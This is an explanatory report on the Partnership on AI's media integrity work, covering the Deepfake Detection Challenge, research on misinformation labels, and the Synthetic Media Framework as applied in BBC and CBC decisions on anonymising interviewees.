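# The Partnership on AI's media integrity program and its work with newsrooms

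## What the program is and how it began

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, news organizations, civil society groups and academics to agree on practices for artificial intelligence. Its AI and Media Integrity program addresses how newsrooms and social media platforms should handle altered or generated images, video and audio. Since 2018 the program has helped govern a contest for software that detects fake video, worked with the nonprofit First Draft to study how Americans respond to labels on posts, and written a voluntary framework for those who make and publish AI-generated media.

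Amazon, DeepMind/Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft created the Partnership on AI (PAI) in September 2016. They promised board seats to academics, nonprofits and ethics specialists in the founding announcement, which appears in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*. Apple joined the five companies on the first board, and all six gave multi-year grants, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance* page. PAI still gets most of its revenue from companies, with corporate gifts at 53% and philanthropy at 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

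The media program consists of a small staff and a steering committee of partner organizations. It grew out of an expert group co-chaired from 2018 by Facebook and WITNESS, a human rights organization that works with video. In September 2019 the Partnership on AI (PAI) replaced that loose group with the steering committee, whose first members were First Draft, WITNESS, the prize foundation XPRIZE, CBC/Radio-Canada, the BBC, The New York Times, Facebook and Microsoft. Amazon, Adobe, Google and the technology nonprofit Meedan joined later. Claire Leibowicz, who has worked at PAI since it began, heads the program and oversees the committee.

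PAI's *Our Team* page lists Leibowicz as Head of AI and Media Integrity and Christian Cardona as the program and research lead. But the program's work is now part of a wider area, which PAI's *AI & Human Connection* page describes without naming a head. The area has two active workstreams, one of which covers synthetic and manipulated content. The other, launched in fall 2026, concerns psychological well-being, and its first product will be guidance on how chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis. The partner list in PAI's 2025 annual report includes the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the Associated Press, but not The New York Times.

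### Detection, provenance and labeling

If a neighbor posts a video of water pouring down your town's main street, you may want to know whether to move your car. There are three broad ways to deal with the chance that the video is misleading.

Detection means looking for signs of alteration. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) lists four kinds of clue: flaws in the picture or sound, an older video that was altered to make the new one, outside knowledge (such as that it has not rained for a week), and other footage of the same place that contradicts the video. Most research, and nearly everything sold as a "detector", looks for the first kind.

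Provenance is the record of where a video came from and how it has changed. If a phone attached a signed record to a video file, viewers could check when the phone made the recording and whether anyone had edited it since. A missing record does not prove that a video is fake, because many authentic files have none.

Labeling means telling viewers about a video's origin, for instance with a note under the post saying it is AI-generated. Someone first has to find that out through detection, provenance or ordinary reporting. An unaltered video can still mislead if its caption is wrong. For example, a detector will find nothing wrong with real footage of a flood from three years ago, even if the caption gives the wrong town and date.

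### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The steering committee's first project was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook, PAI, Microsoft and researchers from several universities announced on September 5, 2019. The contest used "deepfake" to mean a video in which a neural network has put one person's face onto another's. Entrants had to write software that estimated the probability that a ten-second clip was a deepfake. The prizes totaled $1 million, and Facebook spent about $10 million on the whole contest, Engadget reported.

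Much of the work on the contest went into its data. Facebook paid 3,426 actors to appear in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings and let software alter their faces, according to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020). Most earlier collections had fewer than 100 people, many of whom had never agreed to take part. The contest's training set held 119,154 clips, 100,000 of them fake.

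The September announcement had promised that the committee would oversee the contest independently, including scoring the participants. Three months later, the Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity* described a smaller role, in which the committee guided governance and helped shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the terms of access to the models and the entry rules. It doesn't identify any rule that Facebook proposed and the committee changed, so it is hard to credit the committee with any particular feature of the contest. It does report that members asked whether a dataset could reflect the deepfakes people really use to cause harm, and that they pressed for tools that journalists and fact-checkers could use. Facebook, which designed and paid for the contest, was one of the committee's nine members.

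The contest closed on March 31, 2020, with 35,109 models from 2,114 participants. A public leaderboard ranked models on a test set of 4,000 clips during the contest, while a second set of 10,000 clips stayed hidden until the end. Half of the hidden clips came from the internet and half from actors the models had not seen before, and half of all the hidden clips were fakes. The best accuracy on the public set was 82.56%, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). On the hidden set, the winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model that had led the public leaderboard scored about 57% and fell to 905th place.

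Accuracy hides where the failure lay. The organizers ranked entries by log loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a confident mistake costs a great deal. A program that answered "50%" to every clip would score 0.693. Dolhansky and colleagues broke the winners' scores down by the type of video:

| Model | All hidden clips | New actor footage | Internet videos |
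|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

The models did well on footage like the training data, but when tested on videos from the internet, they barely beat a program that always answers "50%", and NTechLab's model did worse than that program. The best model could still rank a random fake above a random real clip about 73% of the time. The low scores probably came from overconfident predictions on unfamiliar material.

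A platform faces a further difficulty that the even split of the test set conceals. Dolhansky and colleagues put the real proportion of deepfakes at perhaps less than one video in a million. Take an imaginary detector far better than any in the contest, which catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of real videos. With a million real videos for each fake, it would raise about 11,000 false alarms for every fake it caught. To correct for this, Dolhansky and colleagues propose a weighted precision,

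wP = TP / (TP + α·FP),

where TP counts the fakes a model catches, FP counts its false alarms, and α says how much rarer fakes are in real traffic than in the test. Even with α at only 100, the winning models' precision fell steeply.

A newsroom is in a better position because its staff examine one suspicious video at a time and have usually found another reason to doubt it, so they can use a detector's score as one more piece of evidence. In a test on internet videos, 98% of those that Seferbekov's model flagged were fake when it was set so strictly that it caught only 10% of the fakes. When it was set to catch 90% of the fakes, 54% of the videos it flagged were fake.

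PAI published its own report on March 12, 2020, before the contest had ended, so its advice owed nothing to these results. The Partnership on AI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* announced six insights, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) sets out the recommendations in more detail:

- Detectors should sort material for human review and work alongside the methods fact-checkers already use. A widely shared 2019 video that made the politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk was real footage that someone had slowed down, so finding AI would not have helped.
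- Test data and scoring rules should reflect how rare fakes are and how much they vary.
- Some of the prize money in such contests should reward design and explanation, for example marking the altered part of a picture, so that people without technical training can use the result.
- Organizers should bring in outside groups early, while the dataset can still change.
- Trusted parties should get new detection code at once, and the public only after six to twelve months.

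Facebook was more relaxed about openness. In VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*, its technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, defended releasing the dataset, arguing that a workable starting point mattered more at that stage than adversaries. The company asked three universities to attack the winning models, and by June it was helping the winners publish their code.

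### Who should have the detectors

The disagreement over timing comes from what Leibowicz and colleagues call the detection dilemma, in which a detector becomes easier to get around as it becomes more accessible. A local reporter needs access to check a suspicious clip, but unlimited access also lets people testing whether a fake will pass learn the detector's weak points by trial and error.

The paper draws on workshops with ten people from media, civil society and industry, three of whom worked in research and development at global media organizations. It ranks the ways of sharing a detector by how much they expose. The most open is to publish a finished model that anyone can run. Next are a service that anyone can query without limit and a published design that others must train for themselves. A controlled service is open only to approved users. The most closed option is for an organization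 to keep the detector to itself, in which case it may not disclose that the detector exists.

Leibowicz and colleagues argue for "goldilocks exposure", a level of access to detectors between total secrecy and full release. Under total secrecy, fewer researchers would work on detection and most defenders would fall behind. They suggest that a few trusted organizations share the strongest detectors, while groups such as First Draft vet journalists for access to weaker versions with a cap on the number of queries. A reporter with a potentially very harmful video could pass it to an organization with a stronger detector. The owner of a controlled service can also withdraw access, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a hostile government steals a New York Times reporter's password, and the company that runs the detector notices the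 surge in queries and locks the account.

One objection is that somebody has to choose who counts as trusted. Vetting takes money and contacts, and the paper acknowledges that journalists in poorer countries could end up with little access. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem after PAI and WITNESS held a workshop with about 50 organizations. It proposed that groups without tools or training be able to send a file to an allied group that has both. It did not settle who gets access, to what, or who decides.

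WITNESS now runs something close to that arrangement, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Its cases show what detectors can do for a newsroom today better than the 2020 scores do, because those scores came from tests on face swaps made with older software. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025), written by two WITNESS staff members, reports that poor image quality left the detectors unable to decide about a video of a Russian politician. Another clip, of strikes on a street in Tehran, was a recording of a screen playing security footage, and each copy had removed some of the traces that detectors need. Many detectors look for faces and are of little use on explosions or fires. In a legal case against protesters in Georgia, a tool flagged a video as AI because it had blurred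 areas and a red circle drawn on it, which human experts recognized as ordinary editing.

Commercial products do better on some material. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested widely used commercial detectors on political deepfakes, and only two of the image tools exceeded 90% accuracy. For an editor, a detector's score is a reason to investigate further, but it is not enough to decide whether to publish. A result of "no AI found" does not prove that a recording is authentic, since an impersonator or a false caption can deceive without AI.

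### The charge that PAI is too close to industry

On October 13, 2020, four months after the contest results, the digital rights organization Access Now resigned from PAI, having been a member for about a year. In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI, and that it had not found PAI changing member companies' attitudes or getting them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted bans on some technologies, including facial recognition for mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that PAI would agree. The letter does not mention the media program.

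Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had run programs for only two years. Lyons cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake contest as evidence of progress. This is weak evidence because Facebook had built and funded the contest itself. Lyons also pointed to changes in PAI's work on fairness but declined to name the companies.

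The Partnership on AI (PAI) has standing rules meant to keep companies from dictating its findings. It treats its primary corporate funding as general support that donors cannot tie to a program. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofit organizations, and directors do not decide the substance of projects. PAI's staff page lists nine directors from each side, if the BBC counts as a nonprofit, and the chair comes from Apple. By 2020 more than half of the partners were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. None of this addresses Access Now's main complaint, that the companies took part and then carried on as before. VentureBeat noted that PAI publishes its list of members but rarely says which of them contributed to a given paper, so outsiders cannot easily trace a company's influence on it.

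## How Americans responded to labels on manipulated media

After fact-checkers establish that a video is misleading, a platform must decide what to tell the people who see it. In May 2019, a week after a slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi spread online, PAI held a workshop with the BBC and WITNESS where technology companies and journalists discussed how to respond to such videos. One group there drafted a first list of ways to manipulate a video. In November 2019, PAI and First Draft announced a research fellowship on how to explain such manipulations to the public (Leibowicz and Wardle, *PAI and First Draft Launch Research Fellowship on Media Manipulation*). First Draft had worked with newsrooms on election misinformation since 2015.

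The fellow was Emily Saltz, who had led design research at The New York Times for a project on the provenance of news photos. When she joined in March 2020, the Partnership on AI gave two reasons the work was urgent. Each platform was inventing its own labels, which could confuse people who use several. Warnings on some false posts might also lead people to believe false posts without warnings, which psychologists call the implied truth effect.

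### MediaReview

Consistent labels require fact-checkers to agree on what to call each kind of manipulation. In early 2020 they did not agree, and had described one misleading video of Joe Biden as "out of context", "deceptively edited", "distorted" and "false", according to Nieman Lab's *Is this video “missing context,” “transformed,” or “edited”?* (2020).

MediaReview is a set of standard tags that fact-checkers add to articles about images or videos so that search engines and platforms can read their verdicts automatically. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research group, developed it with technology companies and The Washington Post, whose staff had proposed the original categories. Platforms may use the tags or ignore them, according to the lab's *What is MediaReview?* (2020).

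The January 2020 draft had six ratings: authentic, missing context, cropped, transformed, edited and image macro. The fact-checker first rates the image or video itself, then rates each claim in it under ClaimReview, an older scheme. The Pelosi video was "transformed", and the claim that she was drunk was "false". A Trump campaign ad was "authentic", because nobody had altered it, but its claim that the president was halving illegal immigration was "false".

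PAI gave feedback on the scheme, and PAI and First Draft used its categories to choose examples for their interviews. Poynter (2025) reported that Google, which had helped build both this scheme and ClaimReview, decided in 2025 to drop ClaimReview from its search results.

### The twelve principles

On June 9, 2020, PAI and First Draft published advice for the people who design labels, in the Partnership on AI's *It matters how platforms label manipulated media*. Its twelve principles are, in short:

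1. Don't draw attention to the misinformation.
2. Make labels noticeable and easy to take in.
3. Encourage people to stop and think.
4. Offer more detail to those who want it.
5. Use a consistent system everywhere.
6. Repeat the facts, not the falsehood.
7. Avoid confrontational language.
8. Cite sources that the user trusts.
9. Admit the label's limits and let people contest it.
10. Show other images of the same event.
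11. Explain how the manipulation works.
12. Fit the label to the platform and measure its effect.

People miss a faint label, but a bold one can draw their eyes to a post they would have scrolled past. One suggested compromise is to highlight the label only when someone lingers on the post. Another option is an overlay that hides the picture until the user clicks, but a badly worded overlay makes people curious about what is behind it. For media that threatens someone's physical safety, the advice was to remove the post or show it to fewer people, since even a brief look leaves a memory that a correction can't erase.

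The fifth principle is the hardest to follow because fact-checkers can't check everything. Any labeling system therefore leaves most posts unlabeled and risks the implied truth effect. PAI and First Draft suggested testing what happens if a platform marks all remaining posts "unchecked".

The sixth principle is based on the finding that familiar statements feel truer, so a label that repeats a false claim to deny it may make people more likely to believe it. The label on an old flood video with a false caption, for example, could give the correct town and date instead.

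The eighth and ninth principles concern trusted sources and appeals. People seem to care more about a source's trustworthiness than its expertise, so a favorite YouTube personality might persuade them better than a fact-checker they have never heard of. Users also need a quick way to appeal a label, because labelers make mistakes.

The principles draw on hundreds of studies, but PAI and First Draft warned that much of this research took place in artificial settings and that the evidence was stronger for some principles than for others. They planned to study labels with real users next.

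### Interviews about a shark

*Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* (Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle, 2020) began with hour-long remote interviews with 15 Americans. The researchers chose people likely to encounter misinformation. All 15 said they used at least one site from the Iffy Index, a list of news sites with poor factual records, and that they saw and shared information about COVID-19 on social media at least weekly. Eight were Republicans, four were Democrats and three were Independents. Because the group was small and unrepresentative, the interviews can show what kinds of reaction exist but not how common they are.

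The interviewers showed everyone three versions of a doctored photo of a shark on a highway, each with a different label. In the Reddit version, other users had applied the label. In the Instagram version, an overlay with the fact-checkers' verdict hid the photo. In the Twitter version, the words "Manipulated Media" appeared below the photo, which stayed visible.

The overlay caused the most offense. Several participants called it insulting or a form of censorship, and one said people were smart enough to tell whether the shark was real. Another preferred Twitter's label to Facebook's because it seemed to come from a machine rather than from human checkers.

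Participants were much more willing to accept an overlay on a different picture, edited so that the sign on a Gates Foundation building read "Center for Global Human Population Reduction". They judged the two fakes by the harm each could do. The Partnership on AI's *Labeling Misinformation Isn't Enough. Here's What Platforms Need to Do Next* (2021) explains that Facebook and Instagram relied on the fact-checkers' rating, and covered any post rated "False Information" or "Altered". A harmless joke could therefore get the same treatment as a conspiracy theory.

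Eight of the 15 thought platforms had a responsibility to say what was true or false. The other seven found labels judgmental or paternalistic, and some suspected political bias. By PAI's later account, all the skeptics were Republicans or Independents. If so, four of the eleven Republicans and Independents agreed with the Democrats, so party alone did not explain the split.

### Eleven days of diaries

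Many of the interviewees had never come across a label, so Saltz and colleagues recruited 23 other people for the second study, an eleven-day diary. All had seen labels at least occasionally, and the group was more politically balanced, with eight Republicans, eight Democrats and seven others. Participants spent two days answering background questions, seven recording posts from their own feeds, and two sketching how they would redesign a platform. They were asked to record at least five images or videos that provoked a strong reaction or carried a label.

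Participants recorded 121 posts, of which 14 had labels, 13 on Facebook or Instagram and one on YouTube. That is about one label per person every eleven or twelve days, in a group selected for having seen labels before. The true rate may be higher, since some people probably stopped recording once they had their five posts.

Reactions to the labels were as divided as they were in the interviews. One Republican was surprised to see a fact-check on a video by the television host Tucker Carlson, but was glad Facebook had marked it and wanted to read more. Another participant had looked into a labeled post, decided it was correct, and concluded that the fact-checkers were pushing an agenda. Participants rated ten posts "completely inaccurate" and wanted six of them taken down.

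Some of the anger came from labels that people thought were plainly wrong. One woman interviewed had two posts labeled. The first was a meme she considered an obvious joke. The second was a false picture she had shared as a lesson in why people should check facts, and she had said so in the post. She deleted both, saying a label "makes you look like an idiot".

Facebook's image-matching software explains her second case. Once a fact-checker has rated an image, the software finds copies and extends the rating to them. If it matches only the picture, it also labels posts that share the picture to correct it. Saltz and colleagues argue that whether an image misleads depends on the whole post, including its caption and context, so the same image can be misinformation in one post and a correction in another.

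The problems people recorded most often in their diaries differed from the tactics they considered most harmful. When asked which tactics did the most harm, 13 of the 23 named cropping, 10 named selective video editing and nine named photoshopped or deepfake edits. The most common problems in their diaries were media presented in a misleading context, which affected nine people, and media they believed was accurate but others had dismissed as false, which affected eight.

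By February 2022, 43 fact-checking organizations had tagged 1,156 images and videos with MediaReview. They rated 56% of them "missing context", meaning unaltered media that someone had presented inaccurately. Another 20% were originals, often real footage of people saying false things, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview* (2022). A label that says only "manipulated" would have been wrong for most of these items. The share of fabricated pictures is probably higher now, because these figures predate the spread of realistic AI image generators.

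### The 2021 survey

In *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood*, Saltz, Barari and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,207 Americans between March 19 and 22, 2021, to find out how widespread these attitudes were. They asked about "interventions", meaning anything a platform does to a post it considers misleading, such as labeling it, removing it or showing it to fewer people. Respondents came from an opt-in online panel, with quotas to match the population by gender, age and income. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a prediction. Only 52% of respondents passed one of the two attention checks, but excluding those who failed did not change the results.

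Forty-nine percent of respondents had come across an intervention since the November 2020 election. Few seem to have understood how the system worked. About 40% thought platforms checked most or all content for accuracy, and 17.5% weren't sure. The researchers say they don't know the right answer either, because it depends on whether an automatic scan counts as a check.

Democrats supported interventions more than Republicans did, by roughly one standard deviation. If both groups' answers followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen Democrat would be more supportive than a randomly chosen Republican about 76% of the time. Strong Democrats stood out most, with support close to the top of the scale, while independents' views were closer to Republicans'.

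Among people who had seen labels they considered inappropriate, 59% of strong Republicans and 43% of strong Democrats blamed biased judgment. In nearly every group, more people blamed bias than honest mistakes by humans or software.

The interviewees had strong feelings about overlays, but survey respondents supported or opposed labels, removal and reduced distribution to much the same degree. Opponents seem to object to platforms judging posts at all, so a gentler design may not win them over, although the survey did not compare particular designs. People whose own posts had drawn an intervention were no less supportive than others, so the woman with the two labels may not be typical.

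In both parties, people who trusted institutions more were more likely to support interventions, and the link was strongest among Republicans. Trust was only weakly correlated with being a Democrat (0.14). It predicted support for decisions by both other users and algorithms, though the researchers had expected it to predict support only for decisions by users. Trust in a particular institution, such as social media companies, did little to predict whether a person wanted that institution to make the decisions.

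People who had seen interventions they considered appropriate were also more supportive. But these are correlations, and someone who already likes labels may be more inclined to judge a given label fair. The survey also took place a few months after a bitter presidential election, and PAI paid for it. Saltz, Barari and colleagues drew four recommendations from the results:

- **Explainability.** Platforms should explain how they classify posts and how users can appeal. Simple rules, such as WhatsApp's limit on forwarding messages, may be easier to understand than hidden changes to a feed.
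- **Transparency.** Platforms should state what each intervention is for and measure whether it works. If it reduces people's exposure to harmful health misinformation, for instance, they should use it even if part of the public objects.
- **Oversight.** Platforms should consider outside supervision, because many people distrust the companies' motives and no single institution has everyone's confidence.
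- **Trust.** Platforms should reduce wrongly applied labels, and measure and report how often they occur.

The fourth has the most support from the two studies together, since interviewees complained about wrong labels and the survey linked wrong labels to lower support. The case for oversight is weaker. The survey did not test whether an outside supervisor would make anyone trust labels more, and respondents in both parties liked elected officials least of all the possible decision-makers.

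### Whether unpopular labels still work

Both studies measured what people think of labels, not whether labels change what people believe or share, and Saltz, Barari and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two. The platforms had the data to measure these effects but published little of it. Facebook announced in 2020 that 95% of the time, people who saw its COVID-19 warning labels did not go on to view the content, but it did not explain how it calculated this. Even if the figure is right, it measures how often people clicked, not whether the labels changed what they believed.

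Better evidence came from 21 experiments by Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT, with 14,133 Americans. Participants judged the accuracy of true and false headlines or said whether they would share them, and a randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the warnings still reduced belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%.

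A person can resent a label and still believe the post less. Martel and Rand offer several possible reasons. People may accept that one headline is false while doubting fact-checkers in general, or they may fear looking foolish if they share it. Some Republicans may voice distrust mainly because their party's leaders do. In 2020, Saltz and colleagues suggested that defensive reactions to labels might be common, though their sample was too small to show whether labels made anyone believe a falsehood more strongly. Given Martel and Rand's evidence, the worry that labels strengthen false beliefs is probably overstated.

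The experiments took place in an artificial setting, which PAI's researchers had set out to avoid. People rated headlines in an online survey, without the friends, comments and endless scrolling of a real feed. Most of the false headlines carried a warning, whereas labels were rare in the diaries. The experiments also do not show whether people trust a platform less after years of seeing labels they resent.

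Complaints about wrong labels are better supported by research. When a warning appears on accurate content by mistake, people trust that content less, according to research reviewed in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026). Even correct warnings may make people doubt accurate content. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, which reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, found that fact-checks and similar measures could make people more suspicious of true information as well as false.

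Evidence on who should issue the label is mixed. Some of PAI's interviewees wanted an algorithm to do it, hoping it would be neutral. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) reported an experiment in which fact-checkers' labels did more to stop people sharing false stories than labels from AI, news media or the public. A later experiment found that AI warnings worked best on people who distrust news organizations, which fits what those interviewees said. *Trust the crowd* compared expert fact-checks with Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, and found no significant difference in how much they reduced confidence in false claims, but with only about a hundred participants, it could easily have missed a modest one.

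Most of the labels in PAI's diary study came from Facebook and Instagram. Their owner, Meta, ended its US fact-checking program in early 2025 (Ryan, *2026 census*, 2026). Meta still pays fact-checkers in other countries, although the program's share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, according to Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). PAI's two studies did not interview or survey anyone in the countries where the program still operates.

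## The Synthetic Media Framework and opposite decisions at the BBC and CBC

Besides dealing with other people's misleading images, newsrooms alter their own, for instance to blur the face of a source who could lose a job for speaking. AI gives them new ways to do this. On February 27, 2023, PAI published *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, which it calls the Framework. The Framework is voluntary guidance for newsrooms and everyone else who makes or shares synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio generated or modified, usually with AI.

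PAI wrote the Synthetic Media Framework between January 2022 and January 2023. The program's steering committee and a separate working group each met about it every two weeks. More than 50 organizations contributed, including AI startups, social media platforms, news organizations and human rights groups, according to the FAQ on PAI's website. PAI had the main say over the wording and deliberately kept policymakers' role small. It describes the framework as "like a constitution, not a set of laws".

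### What PAI asks for

The Framework has 20 numbered practices. A few apply to everyone, and the rest apply to one of three groups. Builders make the tools, Creators make media with them, and Distributors publish or host the results. An organization can belong to more than one group. A broadcaster that commissions an AI-altered film and then airs it, for example, is both a Creator and a Distributor.

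Creators should tell the audience how they got informed consent from the people shown, except in reasonable works of art, satire or other expression. News organizations should make sure those people agreed to publication, even if they had agreed to the making of the film.

PAI distinguishes direct disclosure, which the audience can see or hear, such as a caption, from indirect disclosure, which software reads from the file, such as a watermark or signed metadata. Under the framework, builders should include indirect disclosure in whatever their tools produce. Creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially when not knowing about them would change how people see the content. Distributors should disclose other people's synthetic media when they are confident they have detected it. News organizations that show such media should label it so clearly that no reasonable viewer could take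 it for real.

PAI lists 14 harms that synthetic media can cause, including fraud, sexual images made without consent and attempts to deceive voters. It does not rule out any technique, because a realistic fake persona can be used for satire as well as fraud. It says builders should publish rules on how people may use their tools, and platforms should look for harmful synthetic media and label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. A newsroom that unknowingly airs a harmful fake should promptly correct the error.

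Several of the practices begin with phrases such as "take steps to", "make best efforts" or "work towards", which would make a breach hard to prove.

### Who signed up and what they owe

The ten launch partners were Adobe, the BBC, the dating company Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and three startups that make synthetic video or voices (D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia). Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, as did Code for Africa, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the child safety nonprofit Thorn, the image authentication company Truepic, and Meedan. Fact-checking organizations use Meedan's software to run chatbots on messaging apps, and people often ask these chatbots whether something is real.

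Supporters agree to take part in PAI's meetings and to publish an annual case study on how they applied the Framework to a real problem. PAI does not audit or certify them. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) acknowledge that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation. They write that PAI could not make anyone follow the guidance but could insist on the case studies.

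It has done so only in part. PAI's website lists 18 case studies, one from each supporter, though each launch partner agreed in early 2023 to provide one a year. Each organization also chose its own case and wrote its own account, so a supporter with an embarrassing failure could write about something else.

Two of the case studies, from the BBC and CBC News, are about people who would talk only if nobody could recognize them. Each broadcaster considered giving them an artificial face.

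### The BBC gives interviewees new faces

On December 7, 2022, the BBC aired *I'm An Alcoholic: Inside Recovery*, a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous (AA). AA members traditionally do not reveal their identity outside meetings. The main interviewees were recovering alcoholics, so the producers had to hide the faces of most of the film's subjects.

The BBC's rules at the time let producers show anonymous people if they thoroughly blurred or obscured the face and hair. Blurring was preferable to pixelation, which can be reversed. In the Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees*, whose cover wrongly credits Adobe, the BBC explains why it did not want to blur these interviewees. With so many people to hide, blurring would have made the film much less affecting. Some viewers also take a hidden face as a sign that the person has done something wrong, and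 the producers did not want to suggest that about people in recovery.

Instead, the graphics company Glassworks replaced each interviewee's face with a synthetic one that still showed the person's emotions. All the interviewees had agreed to this before filming began. At the start of the program, the narrator said that "deepfake technology" had changed the faces of all the recovering alcoholics to keep them anonymous. Whenever one of them appeared, a caption read "Faces have been digitally altered." One interviewee explained on camera that the change protected people from being judged. Viewers who tuned in late might have seen only the caption, which didn't mention AI or the reason for the change.

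Face swapping added to the film's cost, though the BBC gives no figure. The notices to viewers cost nothing extra. The crew had to film the key interviews earlier than usual to leave time for the graphics work, and all on the same day so that conditions matched. One man's beard made his new face harder to produce.

The BBC calls the project a success, but it had not studied what viewers thought of the face swapping or whether they understood the notices. The Partnership on AI nevertheless credits the notices, in its summary of the case, with letting audiences see the interviewees without the usual bias against hidden faces, a claim for which there is no evidence. The BBC is more careful in its own list of open questions, which includes whether viewers would feel differently about someone with a more attractive face, whether a swap could ever change a person's race, and what would happen if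 a synthetic face looked like a real stranger. The BBC also worries that an easy disguise might tempt producers to grant anonymity to people they should press to speak openly.

PAI's summary also presents the notices as a result of applying the Framework, although the film aired nearly three months before PAI published the Framework. The BBC may have drawn on drafts, since it had helped found the committee that worked on them. But the BBC says the principles fit its existing editorial policy and instincts, and it does not identify anything they changed in the film.

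### CBC turns down an artificial witness

In the CBC case, a local news team was preparing a video report on online romance fraud. One victim, a teacher in his early fifties, had lost tens of thousands of dollars and had not told his family or friends. He would speak only if CBC concealed his identity. CBC's standards normally require full names, with rare exceptions when someone's safety or livelihood might be at risk, and the team decided he qualified for an exception. CBC altered some details when it told the story in the Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI*.

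CBC would normally have blurred his face and sped up or slowed down his voice. This time the producers found software that could turn the footage into a virtual man of about the same age, with a different face and voice but the same tone and emotions. They would have told the audience about the alteration.

The standards office, which has the final say on such matters, refused for three reasons:

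1. The software company was not open about how it used private data. CBC thought it unlikely that anyone would go to the trouble of getting this man's original video from the company, but a more controversial story or a legal dispute could give someone a motive.
2. CBC did not know how much randomness went into the new face and voice. The virtual man might look like a real stranger, or some combination of his features might give away the victim.
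3. CBC is reluctant to invent identities and rarely uses even a pseudonym. Viewers form an impression of someone's character from a face and a voice, even when they know that both are artificial. CBC could not control that impression, and it might be wrong.

CBC also listed pros and cons. The pros were that the virtual man would keep the victim's tone of voice and convey his real emotions, and that a label could reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The cons were that many viewers knew little about AI and might be confused by the virtual man but not by a blurred face, and that his new features might lead them to misjudge the victim's personality. CBC decided that it could not accept even a small chance of misleading people, though it admitted that it had no data on how large the chance was.

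A broadcaster could address the data concern by running the software on its own computers. The BBC has since done face swapping in-house for another production, which it notes keeps people's likenesses away from one more outside company. Better software might reduce the risk of an accidental resemblance. But neither remedy would address CBC's reluctance to invent a person, its most basic objection.

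CBC soon turned the decision into a rule. Its editor-in-chief, Brodie Fenlon, published guidance on AI in a blog post that The Tyee (2026) dates to June 2023. CBC News would not use AI to generate a voice or a new likeness for a confidential source. It would keep to altered voices, blurring and silhouettes, which audiences already understood. It would have to fully disclose any other AI-generated content before people saw, heard or read it.

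### Why the Framework allowed both

| | BBC documentary | CBC News report |
|---|---|---|
| Source's protection | The BBC trusted synthetic faces to keep interviewees anonymous | CBC feared that the new features might give the victim away |
| Control of the data | An outside graphics company worked on the footage | The software company was not open about its use of data |
| Disclosure | Spoken notice at the start, caption at each appearance | Planned, but CBC doubted that a label would be enough |
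| Assumed audience understanding | A clear notice would be enough | Some viewers would misunderstand despite a label |
| House rules | Producers may obscure a face if they are open about it | No risk of misleading viewers, and the standards office decides |

The Framework sets conditions for using synthetic media but does not oblige anyone to use it. The BBC got consent and told viewers it had used synthetic media, while CBC used none and so had nothing to disclose. PAI's guidance would have discouraged a face swap done secretly or without the person's consent, but neither broadcaster was considering that.

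The BBC and CBC made different guesses about audiences. The BBC worried that a blurred face might give a false impression, while CBC worried that an invented face might. Both worries are reasonable, but neither broadcaster had tested them. A fairly inexpensive study could show people the same interview with a blurred face and with a swapped one, then ask what they thought of the speaker and what they believed they had seen.

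Leibowicz and Cardona take CBC's caution as evidence that labels need wider public education about AI to work, though they note that the BBC did not see this as a problem. Because PAI's earlier survey linked trust in institutions to support for labels, they suggest that libraries and other trusted local places could do some of the teaching. They also point to the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, which informed viewers by putting a halo over people whose faces its makers had altered. Viewers who tune in too late for a notice at the start can still see a halo.

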